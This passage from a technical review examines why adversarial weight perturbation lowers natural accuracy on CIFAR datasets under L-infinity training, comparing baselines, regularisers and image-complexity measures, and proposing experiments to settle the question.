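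Wei and colleagues also propose a mechanism based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help a network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can lower it further only by relying less on shared features, which reduces robust accuracy on new images. To check this, Wei and colleagues measured how similar the last-layer features behind different classes' scores were. The similarity grew until the best checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had shrunk by the end of training. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists recent work on other possible causes: the limits of what networks can represent, the stability of training and its dynamics.

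A network can also overfit and be too small at the same time. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 WideResNet, robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the end of training, but the wider network still showed robust overfitting.

### Natural accuracy at the best checkpoint is unstable

Rice and colleagues' figures give another baseline for AWP. The next table compares natural accuracy for plain adversarial training in the two papers, using a PreAct ResNet-18 throughout. The CIFAR-10 figure under L-infinity comes from a separate experiment in which Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training.

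| Dataset | Budget | Plain, Rice and colleagues, best (%) | Plain, AWP paper, best (%) | AWP, best (%) | AWP minus Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity | 89.8 | 92.18 | 93.85 | +4.1 |
| SVHN | L2 | 92.8 | 93.69 | 95.95 | +3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 81.8 | 85.57 | 82.00 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 88.7 | 89.57 | 90.18 | +1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 52.7 | 56.33 | 54.19 | +1.5 |
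| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 62.5 | 62.65 | 65.07 | +2.6 |

AWP doesn't lower natural accuracy in any setting compared with these baselines. The two papers' results differ most under L-infinity, by 2.4 to 3.8 points, which is as large as the losses to be explained. On CIFAR-100 under L-infinity, where Jin and colleagues got 58.02%, results for nominally the same quantity vary by more than five points.

One possible reason is that the best checkpoint is chosen by robust accuracy, which peaks just after the learning rate drops, when the network is changing quickly. Choosing a slightly different epoch could change natural accuracy by several points. At the last checkpoint, the two papers' results differ by no more than about half a point in the five rows where both used the same network. It is therefore safer to compare natural accuracy at the last checkpoint, where AWP lowers it in two cases and only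 the drop on CIFAR-10 is large.

### The SVHN baseline

The robust accuracies also differ on SVHN, and by more. Each figure below is for the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, except the single figure from Jin and colleagues, who do not name the checkpoint.

| Training | Test attack | Robust, L-infinity (%) | Robust, L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Rice and colleagues | PGD-10 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
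| Plain, Jin and colleagues | PGD-20 | 60.91 | 66.76 |
| Plain, Yu and colleagues | PGD-20 | 53.22 | 66.71 |
| Plain, AWP paper | PGD-20 | 53.36 | 66.87 |
| AWP, AWP paper | PGD-20 | 59.12 | 72.57 |

Under both norms, AWP's robust accuracy is about two points lower than Rice and colleagues got with plain adversarial training. The test attack is unlikely to explain the gap. Rice and colleagues used ten PGD steps instead of 20, but Jin and colleagues got almost the same L-infinity result with 20. The choice of checkpoint can't explain it either, since Rice and colleagues and the AWP paper both picked the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on test images.

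The training settings are a more likely cause. Rice et al. and Jin et al. trained on SVHN with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and an L-infinity step size of 2/255. Yu et al. report a learning rate of 0.1 and a step size of 1/255. The AWP paper also reports a step size of 1/255, and a learning rate of 0.1 for another SVHN experiment.

The smaller step makes the training attack weaker. A pixel value can move at most 10/255 from its random starting point in ten steps of 1/255, so a value that starts near one edge of the budget can't reach the other. This affects up to 37.5% of values, those that start more than 10/255 from the edge they are moving towards. Ten steps of 2/255 are enough to reach either edge from any starting point.

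These differences could account for the L-infinity results, but not for all the L2 results. Jin and colleagues used the lower learning rate and the same L2 step size as Rice and colleagues, yet their robust accuracy was eight points lower, for unknown reasons.

The discrepancy makes AWP's gain in robust accuracy on SVHN doubtful. The AWP paper reports a rise of 5.76 points at the best checkpoint under L-infinity, but some or all of that may come from compensating for a poorly trained baseline. AWP might still improve a stronger baseline, but nobody has reported running it with the better settings.

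AWP still has higher natural accuracy when the baseline changes, although the size of the gain is uncertain. Under L-infinity, the gain is 1.67 points in the AWP paper, 0.68 against Jin and colleagues' baseline and about 4.1 against Rice and colleagues'. AWP raises both natural and robust accuracy in its own paper, but compared with either of these stronger baselines it has higher natural and lower robust accuracy, which looks more like a trade-off than an improvement.

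### Four other regularisers on CIFAR-10

If L-infinity training leaves a network with little spare capacity, any regulariser should reduce natural accuracy more under L-infinity training than under L2 training. Wu and colleagues compared AWP with four other regularisers on CIFAR-10. Two of them penalise large weights, one using the L1 norm of the weights and the other using the L2 norm, and these norms are unrelated to the attack budgets. The other two are Cutout, which hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

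The table gives the change in natural accuracy, in percentage points, relative to plain adversarial training. The last column has Rice and colleagues' results for the same four regularisers, compared with their early-stopped network.

| Regulariser | L-infinity, best | L-infinity, last | L2, best | L2, last | Rice and colleagues, L-infinity, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 weight penalty | −2.80 | −1.14 | −1.53 | −0.47 | +2.8 |
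| L2 weight penalty | −4.52 | −2.59 | −1.00 | −1.21 | +3.3 |
| Cutout | −4.58 | −1.10 | −1.21 | −0.95 | +1.8 |
| Mixup | −6.81 | −6.06 | −2.28 | −2.05 | −0.8 |
| AWP | −3.57 | −3.45 | +0.61 | +0.75 | – |

At the best checkpoint, the four older methods lowered natural accuracy by 2.8 to 6.8 points under L-infinity and by 1.0 to 2.3 points under L2. However, the L-infinity losses are measured against the doubtful 85.57% baseline, and Rice and colleagues found gains for three of the four methods. The baseline can't explain all of the disagreement, because Rice and colleagues' regularised networks also had natural accuracies 1.8 to 4.1 points higher than Wu and colleagues'.

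The last checkpoint is again more informative. At that point, all five methods do worse under L-infinity than under L2, although the difference for cutout is only 0.15 points. This supports the idea that regularisation in general does more harm under L-infinity. One reservation is that Wu and colleagues took the regularisers' strengths from L-infinity experiments and reused them under L2.

The explanation doesn't predict that AWP would be the only regulariser to raise natural accuracy under L2. The other regularisers may have failed to do so because they are poor at preventing overfitting. From the best to the last checkpoint under L2, robust accuracy fell by 4.2 points with either weight penalty, 3.2 with plain adversarial training, 1.9 with mixup, 1.7 with cutout and 0.6 with AWP. The weight penalties lowered natural accuracy without reducing overfitting. Cutout and mixup reduced overfitting,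 but they also change the training images, which may itself lower natural accuracy.

### Dropout on digits and photographs

Yang and colleagues tested another regulariser, dropout, on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and report the gaps between training and test accuracy. They used only L-infinity attacks and measured robust accuracy with PGD-10. Each cell gives the result without dropout, then with it.

| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural gap | Robust gap |
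|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain | 91.68 → 93.05 | 54.17 → 57.90 | 5.11 → −0.14 | 25.74 → 6.48 |
| SVHN | TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83 → 93.46 | 58.12 → 63.24 | 5.35 → 0.45 | 23.88 → 5.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 83.51 → 85.20 | 43.51 → 43.07 | 16.33 → 14.51 | 49.94 → 44.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 → 84.69 | 48.58 → 52.32 | 14.47 → 11.91 | 42.65 → 26.49 |

With plain adversarial training, dropout raised both natural and robust test accuracy on SVHN, but only natural test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the gap between training and test accuracy to the test accuracy gives the accuracy on training images. On SVHN, dropout lowered natural accuracy on training images by 3.88 points, from 96.79% to 92.91%, but shrank the gap by 5.25 points, so natural accuracy on test images rose by 1.37 points. On CIFAR-10, dropout barely changed natural accuracy on training images, from 99.84% to 99.71%,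 and shrank the gap by 1.82 points.

These CIFAR-10 networks weren't underfitting. Without dropout, the plain network also classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack. Natural accuracy was higher with dropout in all eight comparisons, which cover four robust training settings on each dataset. The photographs and the L-infinity budget are therefore not enough on their own to make a regulariser reduce natural accuracy.

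This is compatible with the explanation if Yang and colleagues' networks were large enough, or had trained long enough, to fit the perturbed images well. It's harder to reconcile with AWP's loss of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the last checkpoint, because the AWP paper's small network had also fitted most of its training images by then, even under attack. Either AWP is a much stronger constraint than a little dropout, or it lowers natural accuracy in some other way. Yang and colleagues also used a higher dropout rate on SVHN (0.5) than on CIFAR-10 (0.2), which could explain why the gaps shrank more on SVHN.

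### Perturbing the weights only for fitted images

If AWP harms natural accuracy by making training harder on images the network hasn't yet fitted, leaving those images out when calculating the weight perturbation should help. Yu and colleagues' Robust Weight Perturbation (RWP) does this by using only images whose adversarial loss is below a threshold to calculate the perturbation, in up to ten steps. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN the threshold is 1.7, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 18%. Early in training, few images have a loss this low, so the weights are hardly perturbed.

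Yu and colleagues tested natural accuracy with WideResNets on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity.

| Training method | No weight perturbation (%) | AWP (%) | RWP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.52 | 85.67 | 86.86 |
| TRADES | 84.42 | 84.55 | 86.14 |
| RST | 89.88 | 88.01 | 88.87 |

RWP has higher natural accuracy than AWP in each case, by 0.9 to 1.6 points. With plain training and TRADES it also beats the network without weight perturbation, although the 0.34-point gain with plain training is smaller than the variation between runs. This result most directly supports the underfitting half of the explanation, because RWP changes how AWP treats the images that the network has not fitted. However, RWP also uses more steps to find the weight shift, and Yu and colleagues didn't report natural accuracy under L2.

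The gains in robust accuracy warrant more caution. With plain training, compared with no weight perturbation, RWP raised accuracy by 7.4 points under PGD-20 but by only 2.1 points under C&W, an attack that maximises a different loss. On SVHN, RWP's robust accuracy was 61.15% under L-infinity attacks and 73.35% under L2 attacks, not meaningfully better than the plain adversarial training of Rice and colleagues.

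### A regulariser that raises natural accuracy everywhere

Jin and colleagues' method, S2O, penalises correlations between a network's weights. Measuring these directly takes too much computation, so S2O estimates them from correlations between the activations that feed the last layer, on both unmodified and attacked images. S2O increases training time by about 20%. The 2026 version of the paper tests it with a PreAct ResNet-18 in the same six settings as the AWP case study.

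| Dataset | Natural, L-infinity (%) | Change | Natural, L2 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.17 → 93.39 | +0.22 | 94.02 → 94.93 | +0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.41 → 83.65 | +1.24 | 88.83 → 89.57 | +0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.02 → 58.45 | +0.43 | 64.21 → 65.32 | +1.11 |

Natural accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-20 both rise in all six cases. Under L-infinity, natural accuracy rises most on CIFAR-10 and least on SVHN, the reverse of what the AWP pattern would suggest. A regulariser can therefore improve natural accuracy on photographs under L-infinity even with the small network.

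Its strength matters, however. Jin and colleagues varied the weight α of the penalty on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity.

| α | Natural (%) | PGD-20, training images (%) | PGD-20, test images (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.41 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 83.43 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 46.5 |
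| 0.4 | 82.54 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 46.7 |

Robust accuracy on the training images falls steadily as α grows, while natural accuracy rises until α = 0.1 and then declines. This is what we would expect if a weak regulariser mainly reduces overfitting and a stronger one increasingly prevents the network from fitting the images. AWP's loss of natural accuracy could therefore mean only that its weight shift was too large for a small network on CIFAR under L-infinity. At α = 0.3, accuracy is above the baseline under PGD-20 but below it under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would make the useful range of α look wider than it is.

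### Weight perturbation without attacked images

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the weights during ordinary training on unmodified images. AWP is roughly SAM combined with adversarial training, so comparing the two helps show whether weight perturbation itself harms natural accuracy.

Zhang, He and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) raised natural accuracy from 94.5% to as much as 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.5% to 78.8% on CIFAR-100. The gains depended on the size of the weight perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the largest perturbation they tried brought natural accuracy back to 94.5%.

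In the same study, adding AWP on CIFAR-10 lowered natural accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0% under the L-infinity budget and raised it from 89.2% to 89.7% under the L2 budget, averaged over three runs. These results add an L2 comparison to the original AWP experiments and agree with them on the direction of the change, although the standard deviation between runs may be almost as large as the 0.5-point gain.

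These results fit the explanation if the three training problems are ranked by difficulty. Weight perturbation improves natural accuracy when the images are unmodified, improves it slightly under the L2 budget and lowers it under the L-infinity budget.

Zhang, He and colleagues also provide the basis for a rival account. They analyse data with one strong feature and many weak ones, similar to the data used by Tsipras and colleagues, and measure the ratio of the weight a linear classifier gives the strong feature to the weight it gives the weak ones. If η is the mean of a weak feature, L-infinity training with a radius ε below η multiplies this ratio by η/(η − ε). SAM multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3, where ε is now the size of a small weight perturbation. A radius of η/2 doubles the ratio, whereas a weight perturbation of 0.1 raises it by less than 1%.

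Weight perturbation thus works in the same direction as an L-infinity attack, but much more weakly. The analysis doesn't cover the two combined, but if the same holds there, AWP would act like a slightly larger attack radius and could lower natural accuracy even in a network with ample capacity.

### Measurements that could settle the question

The most useful measurement would be natural accuracy on the training images, with and without AWP, in all six settings of the case study. The underfitting explanation holds only if AWP lowers this accuracy by more than it shrinks the gap between natural training and test accuracy on CIFAR under L-infinity, and shrinks the gap by more than it lowers training accuracy in the other four settings. If natural accuracy on CIFAR training images stayed about the same while test accuracy fell, underfitting couldn't be the cause.

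A second test would vary γ, the limit on AWP's weight shift. As γ increases, natural accuracy should rise and then fall, as it did with S2O, in every setting where the network overfits on unmodified images. The peak should come at a smaller γ where the images are harder to fit, and a wider network should move it to a larger γ. If the rival account is right, a wider network would not remove the loss of natural accuracy.

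Comparing L-infinity and L2 budgets of similar difficulty would help to separate the effect of underfitting from that of the norm's shape. In Zhang, He and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training gave 64.3% natural accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and 64.2% at the standard L2 budget. If AWP's effect on natural accuracy depends on difficulty rather than the shape of the norm, AWP should raise natural accuracy by a similar amount at these two budgets.

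Any such experiment should report both checkpoints, choose the best one on held-out images, and repeat the SVHN runs with a learning rate of 0.01 and a step size of 2/255. Without a stronger SVHN baseline, a gain on that dataset could come from correcting poor training settings.

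## Does image complexity explain the difference?

The AWP case study attributed the loss of natural accuracy on CIFAR to photographs being more complicated than digits. But the photographs are the same under both norms, so complexity could explain the pattern only in combination with the attack.

On this version of the hypothesis, AWP lowers natural accuracy only when the images are complicated and the attack budget is hard to withstand. The standard L-infinity budget is harder to withstand than the L2 budget, so AWP should lower natural accuracy in two of the six settings, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under L-infinity, and those are the two where it did. This match is weak evidence, because the hypothesis was built to fit these results and SVHN differs from the CIFAR datasets in many other ways. The hypothesis also requires that CIFAR images be more complicated by some independent measure, for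 which there is good evidence, and that this complexity cause AWP's loss of accuracy, for which there is almost no evidence.

### A theorem about spread-out classes

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, make the most developed argument that complicated images are harder to defend. They treat an image as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, with one dimension per pixel value, and each class as a cloud of points. U is the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, scaled so that a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. If the images in a class resemble each other, they occupy a small part of the cube and U is large. A low U means that the class is varied, so they informally use U as a measure of complexity, with lower values meaning more complex images.

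Their theorem holds for any classifier and any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This is the corrected form of the bound given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The proof relies on the fact that in a high-dimensional cube, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the cube. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes form such a region. Points more than ε away from that region are safe. Their total volume is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε), so the fraction of the class that is safe is at most U times that volume.

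At an L2 radius of 0.5, the formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.145U, so a class spread evenly over the cube (U = 1) would have at least 85% of its images misclassified or open to attack. Once U reaches 7, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Real classes easily exceed that value. U would be above 21 even if each of the 3,072 values in a class's images left only a thousandth of its range unused.

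The bound is even weaker under L-infinity. The same formula applies, with ε as the L-infinity radius, but at 8/255 it gives no guarantee for any value of U. The density argument is therefore least informative for the norm under which AWP lost natural accuracy.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how tightly real classes are packed by computing the volume of a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For photographs of 30 kinds of food at 32×32 pixels, the box for a typical class had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁴. With a U as large as this implies, the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only for changes with an L2 length of about 28, more than fifty times the standard budget. They didn't measure SVHN or CIFAR, but classes of small photographs are probably far too concentrated for the theorem to apply at realistic radii.

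### Enlarged digits and shrunken photographs

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether CIFAR-10 was harder to defend than MNIST because its images have more values (3,072 instead of 784), as some researchers had suspected. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 56×56 pixels, or 3,136 values, by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones. CIFAR-10 was still far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, and they attributed this largely to its greater complexity.

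The experiment makes the number of values an unlikely cause, but it doesn't isolate complexity, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 also differ in colour, contrast and subject. Enlarging the digits doubles every L2 distance between them, and Shafahi and colleagues prove that the change needed to fool the best possible classifier doubles as well. The enlarged digits are therefore easier to defend than the originals at a fixed L2 radius. The experiment measured how many images an L2 attack could flip, whereas the AWP result concerns the natural accuracy that a defence gains or loses.

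Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged digits too simple a test to be conclusive. They instead shrank large photographs to sizes between 400 and 64 pixels per side. At each size they trained 16 models and measured the smallest L2 attack that fooled a model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust model on the food photographs, the larger images were easier to attack only relative to their size. The mean squared change per value was 5.6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64, but the larger image has 39 times as many values, so the L2 length of the whole change was greater, about 5.2 compared with 2.0.

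SVHN and CIFAR images all have 3,072 values, so input size can't explain any difference between them.

### Measuring the complexity of the three datasets

One measure of complexity is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the images in a collection vary. Pictures of a single object turning on one axis have an intrinsic dimension of one, however many pixels they have. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In a space of many dimensions, an image's neighbours tend to be at almost the same distance from it. If T₁ to T_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate for one image is

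1 / [ average of ln(T_k / T_j) for j from 1 to k − 1 ]

Neighbours at distances of 8, 9 and 10 give an estimate of 6.1, while neighbours at 9, 9.5 and 10 give 12.8. For a whole dataset, Pope and colleagues averaged the bracketed term over all images and then inverted the average.

Compressed size measures the detail in a single image. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, losslessly compressed images from twelve datasets. They also trained a generative model, which assigns a probability to every image, on CIFAR-10 alone. A more probable image needs fewer bits to encode. The model needed about half as many bits for SVHN digits as for new CIFAR-10 photographs. Across all twelve datasets, smaller compressed size was strongly associated with higher probability.

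The table sets these measurements beside AWP's effect on natural accuracy in the case study.

| | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension, 3 neighbours | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Intrinsic dimension, 20 neighbours | 19 | 23 | 26 |
| Chance of a larger PNG file than a CIFAR-10 image | 7.7% | 48.3% | – |
| Bits per value under the CIFAR-10 model | 1.19 | 2.27 | 2.21 |
| AWP's effect, L-infinity, best (points) | +1.67 | −2.14 | −3.57 |
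| AWP's effect, L-infinity, last (points) | +2.74 | −0.22 | −3.45 |
| AWP's effect, L2, best (points) | +2.26 | +2.42 | +0.61 |
| AWP's effect, L2, last (points) | +1.97 | +3.90 | +0.75 |

Every measure in the table ranks SVHN as the simplest of the three datasets, which supports the premise in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* that the CIFAR photographs are more complicated. The size of the difference is much less certain. Pope and colleagues tried three other estimators of intrinsic dimension, which gave 6 to 21 for SVHN and 7 to 96 for CIFAR-10, though each still ranked SVHN lowest. Their preferred estimator also has a ceiling, since it gave about 29 for synthetic images with 64 adjustable variables and for those with 128.

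Under L-infinity, AWP's effect follows intrinsic dimension at both checkpoints. Natural accuracy rises on SVHN, falls on CIFAR-100 and falls further on CIFAR-10. This is the case study's best evidence for the complexity hypothesis, but it is weak. Three datasets can be ranked in only six ways, so the match could easily be chance. The order of the two CIFAR datasets also reverses at the best checkpoint if Jin and colleagues' baselines replace the original ones. The ranking doesn't hold under L2, where AWP helps most on CIFAR-100. Compressed size doesn't explain the effects any better. It is about the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but AWP's effects on them at the last checkpoint differ by more than three points under each norm.

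None of these measures takes the labels into account. A classifier must distinguish 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100, which affects natural accuracy much more than the small difference in image complexity would suggest. In Hou and Liu's experiments with ResNet-18, plain adversarial training at 8/255 lowered natural accuracy by 11.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 points on CIFAR-100.

It is also unclear why complexity should make AWP harmful. Pope and colleagues generated 32×32 pictures of two dog breeds with 16 to 128 adjustable variables and trained a ResNet-18 to tell the breeds apart. With more variables, the network needed more training images to reach the same test error, while changing the size of the pictures made little difference. So for a fixed number of training images, greater complexity means more overfitting, which a regulariser such as AWP is supposed to reduce. Complexity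 would make AWP harmful only if it also made attacked images hard to fit during training. Pope and colleagues didn't test this, because they used no attacks.

### Changing the pixels but not the objects

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered the pixel values of CIFAR-10 while leaving the objects recognisable. Their saturation operation pushes each value x towards 0 or 1:

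x ← ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Ding and colleagues trained new networks at each saturation level, p, and tested them on images saturated to the same level. At p = 2 the image doesn't change. At p = 16 a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91, and as p grows without limit every value becomes 0 or 1.

Up to p = 16, saturation hardly affected the natural accuracy of undefended networks, so the task had not become much harder. In networks given plain adversarial training under the L-infinity budget, however, saturation raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7% and lowered natural accuracy from 85.4% to 80.0%. The subjects, labels and number of training images stayed the same, so robust accuracy depends heavily on the distribution of pixel values.

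The fall in natural accuracy matters more for the AWP question. Saturation made the images much easier to defend, but adversarial training then reduced natural accuracy more than it had before. How easily an attack succeeds on a dataset is therefore a poor predictor of how much a defence reduces natural accuracy there. This weakens any inference from Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, which measured only attack success.

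A second comparison seems to fit the complexity hypothesis better. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 lowered natural accuracy by 11.5 points, from 92.7% to 81.2%. Ding and colleagues then used an edge detector to reduce each picture to an outline. The outlines were harder to classify, with an accuracy of 88.3% without adversarial training, but adversarial training lowered that accuracy by only 1.1 points.

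The outlines are simpler pictures of the same clothes, but the smaller loss may come from their having only two brightness levels. Every value in an outline is either 0 or 1, and an attacker who can change it by at most 0.3 can't move it past the halfway point. Rounding each value to the nearer of 0 and 1 would therefore undo the attack completely, however intricate the outline is.

Ding and colleagues also show mathematically that the labelling can matter more than the images. In an example adapted from theirs, the images are pure noise, with each of the 3,072 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One rule labels each image by whether its first value exceeds one half, and the other by whether the sum of all its values exceeds the average sum, 1,536. Both rules use the same images, so no measure of image complexity can distinguish the two cases. The table shows, for each rule, the share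 of images whose label an attacker can flip when the classifier follows the rule exactly.

| Labelling rule | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 6% | 100% |
| Sum of all values | nearly 100% | 92% |

The L-infinity attacker can shift the first value by only 0.03 but can shift the sum by 96, six times its standard deviation of 16. The L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation on the first value, or spread it over all the values and shift the sum by 28. The norm therefore determines which rule is harder to defend. If complexity matters for AWP, the relevant kind probably involves how label information is spread over the pixels, which neither intrinsic dimension nor compressed size measures.

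### Other differences between SVHN and CIFAR

Any property that SVHN has and both CIFAR datasets lack fits the L-infinity pattern as well as image simplicity does. One such property is the amount of data, since SVHN has the most training images per class. But AWP's effect doesn't simply follow the amount of data. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, yet AWP's effect on natural accuracy was more favourable on CIFAR-100 under both norms and at both checkpoints.

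The training settings differed too. The SVHN networks used a smaller PGD step, so they trained against a weaker L-infinity attack than the CIFAR networks did, although the budget was the same.

Overfitting also began much earlier on SVHN, where the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training under L-infinity peaked at about the tenth epoch. The best checkpoint therefore comes from early in training. If AWP delays overfitting, its best checkpoint will come later, and the extra training alone could raise natural accuracy. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because AWP was still 2.74 points ahead at the last checkpoint, when both networks had trained for 200 epochs.

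Some kinds of image augmentation, which means training on slightly altered copies, suit photographs better than house numbers. The AWP experiments on CIFAR-10 used random crops and mirror images. Mirroring adds variety to photographs because a mirrored truck is still a truck, but it can't safely be used on house numbers because most digits are no longer valid when mirrored.

Brightness and contrast could also matter. Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 images brighter or darker by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. This barely affected undefended networks but considerably changed both the natural and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones. House numbers and photographs may well differ in brightness by a similar amount. A budget of 8/255 also does more damage to a faint digit than to a bold one, because it is a larger share of the contrast between the digit and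 its background.

Finally, a network can fit SVHN's mislabelled digits and cluttered crops only by memorising them, which may harm its accuracy on other images. A regulariser that discourages memorisation could therefore raise natural accuracy on SVHN, whether or not digits are simple images. Nobody has measured how much any of these differences contributes to the AWP result.

### A method that helped photographs and hurt digits

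Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, found the opposite pattern with a different method. They trained each network on unmodified and attacked images together, which they call co-training. The networks were Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them along with an extra learned vector, the classification token. Rebuffi and colleagues gave each network two of these tokens, one for unmodified images and one for attacked images, and shared all other weights. Training minimised

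α · L(unmodified image, first token) + (1 − α) · max over δ of L(attacked image, second token)

where α sets the balance between the two kinds of image. The table gives natural accuracy in per cent with the first token in use, for different L-infinity radii in training.

| Training radius | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.48 | 97.88 | 94.63 | 79.21 |
| 1/255 | 99.56 | 98.38 | 96.68 | 80.88 |
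| 2/255 | 99.67 | 98.14 | 97.07 | 81.02 |
| 4/255 | 99.68 | 97.83 | 97.00 | 80.97 |
| 8/255 | 99.71 | 96.18 | 96.34 | 81.27 |

At 8/255, co-training lowered natural accuracy by 1.70 points on SVHN and raised it by 1.71 on CIFAR-10 and 2.06 on CIFAR-100. These results contradict the idea that attacked images at this radius generally help with simple pictures and hurt with complicated ones. Simplicity doesn't explain the loss on SVHN either, because MNIST has a lower intrinsic dimension in Pope and colleagues' main estimates, and natural accuracy on MNIST rose slightly at every radius.

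The study doesn't contradict the AWP result, because its baseline is an undefended network, whereas the AWP case study's is plain adversarial training. A network using the first token also has almost no robustness. On ImageNet, Rebuffi and colleagues report natural accuracy of 83.56% and robust accuracy of 0.01% with the first token, and 77.69% and 49.87% with the second. The undefended network's natural accuracy was 82.64%, so co-training improved natural accuracy only with the first token, which left the network open to attack.

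The networks also had more to gain from regularisation than those in the AWP experiments, because Vision Transformers trained from scratch on small datasets tend to do worse than convolutional networks such as ResNets. Rebuffi and colleagues present co-training as a way to regularise them. The undefended network already had 97.88% accuracy on SVHN, which left less room for improvement than on either CIFAR dataset. That could explain why the gains on SVHN were small at low radii, but not why accuracy fell at a radius of 8/255.

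A closer comparison would set natural accuracy with the second token on SVHN and CIFAR against that of the same transformer with plain adversarial training. The published results for these datasets cover only the first token.

### An experiment that varies complexity alone

Pope and colleagues' synthetic images allow a direct test of the hypothesis. Their generator, BigGAN, turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture of a chosen class. Fixing all but d of these numbers at zero produces pictures with an intrinsic dimension of at most d. Datasets made with different values of d can have the same classes, image size and number of images, and each picture's chosen class serves as its label.

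To test this, one would train networks with and without AWP on datasets with d between, say, 4 and 128, under both standard budgets. If complexity and a demanding attack together cause the loss, AWP should raise natural accuracy under L-infinity at low d and lower it at high d. Under L2, the switch from gain to loss should come at a higher d or not at all. If AWP's effect stayed the same as d grew, complexity in this sense would not be the cause.

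Increasing d also makes the task harder to learn from a fixed number of images. A second series should therefore add training images as d grows, until undefended networks reach the same natural accuracy on every dataset. The generator can produce as many as needed. The experimenters would also have to check that brightness, contrast and the distance between classes stay roughly constant, and adjust the images if they don't.

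A version using letters would be closer to SVHN. Pope and colleagues drew characters in various fonts and applied up to four transformations (scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing). Their estimate of intrinsic dimension, based on five nearest neighbours, rose from 3.2 with no transformations to 9.4 with all four. They also raised the dimension of CIFAR-10 by adding random noise, but that would be a poor test for AWP because noise also hides detail and changes the distribution of pixel values.

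A companion experiment could keep the images fixed and change only the labels. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 belong to 20 broader groups, such as aquatic mammals, so models can be trained to sort the same images into either 100 classes or 20 groups. If AWP under L-infinity lowered natural accuracy with 100 labels but not with 20, image complexity couldn't explain the difference.

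## Raising natural accuracy under L-infinity with data, model size and combined classifiers

In the AWP case study, plain adversarial training under the L-infinity budget ended with a natural accuracy of 84.56% on CIFAR-10. Later robust networks have passed 93% on CIFAR-10 with the same budget, so the loss of natural accuracy from adversarial training doesn't depend on the dataset and budget alone. Most of the improvement came from extra training images, with less from larger networks and new training objectives. A few methods reach 95%, but they either lose much of the robust accuracy or rely partly on an undefended network.

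It is still much easier to beat plain adversarial training on natural accuracy than to match an undefended network. For comparison, the undefended networks in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) reached 95.43% on CIFAR-10, 79.30% on CIFAR-100 and 96.85% on SVHN, using a WideResNet-34-10 for both CIFAR datasets and a PreAct ResNet-18 for SVHN.

### Training on generated images

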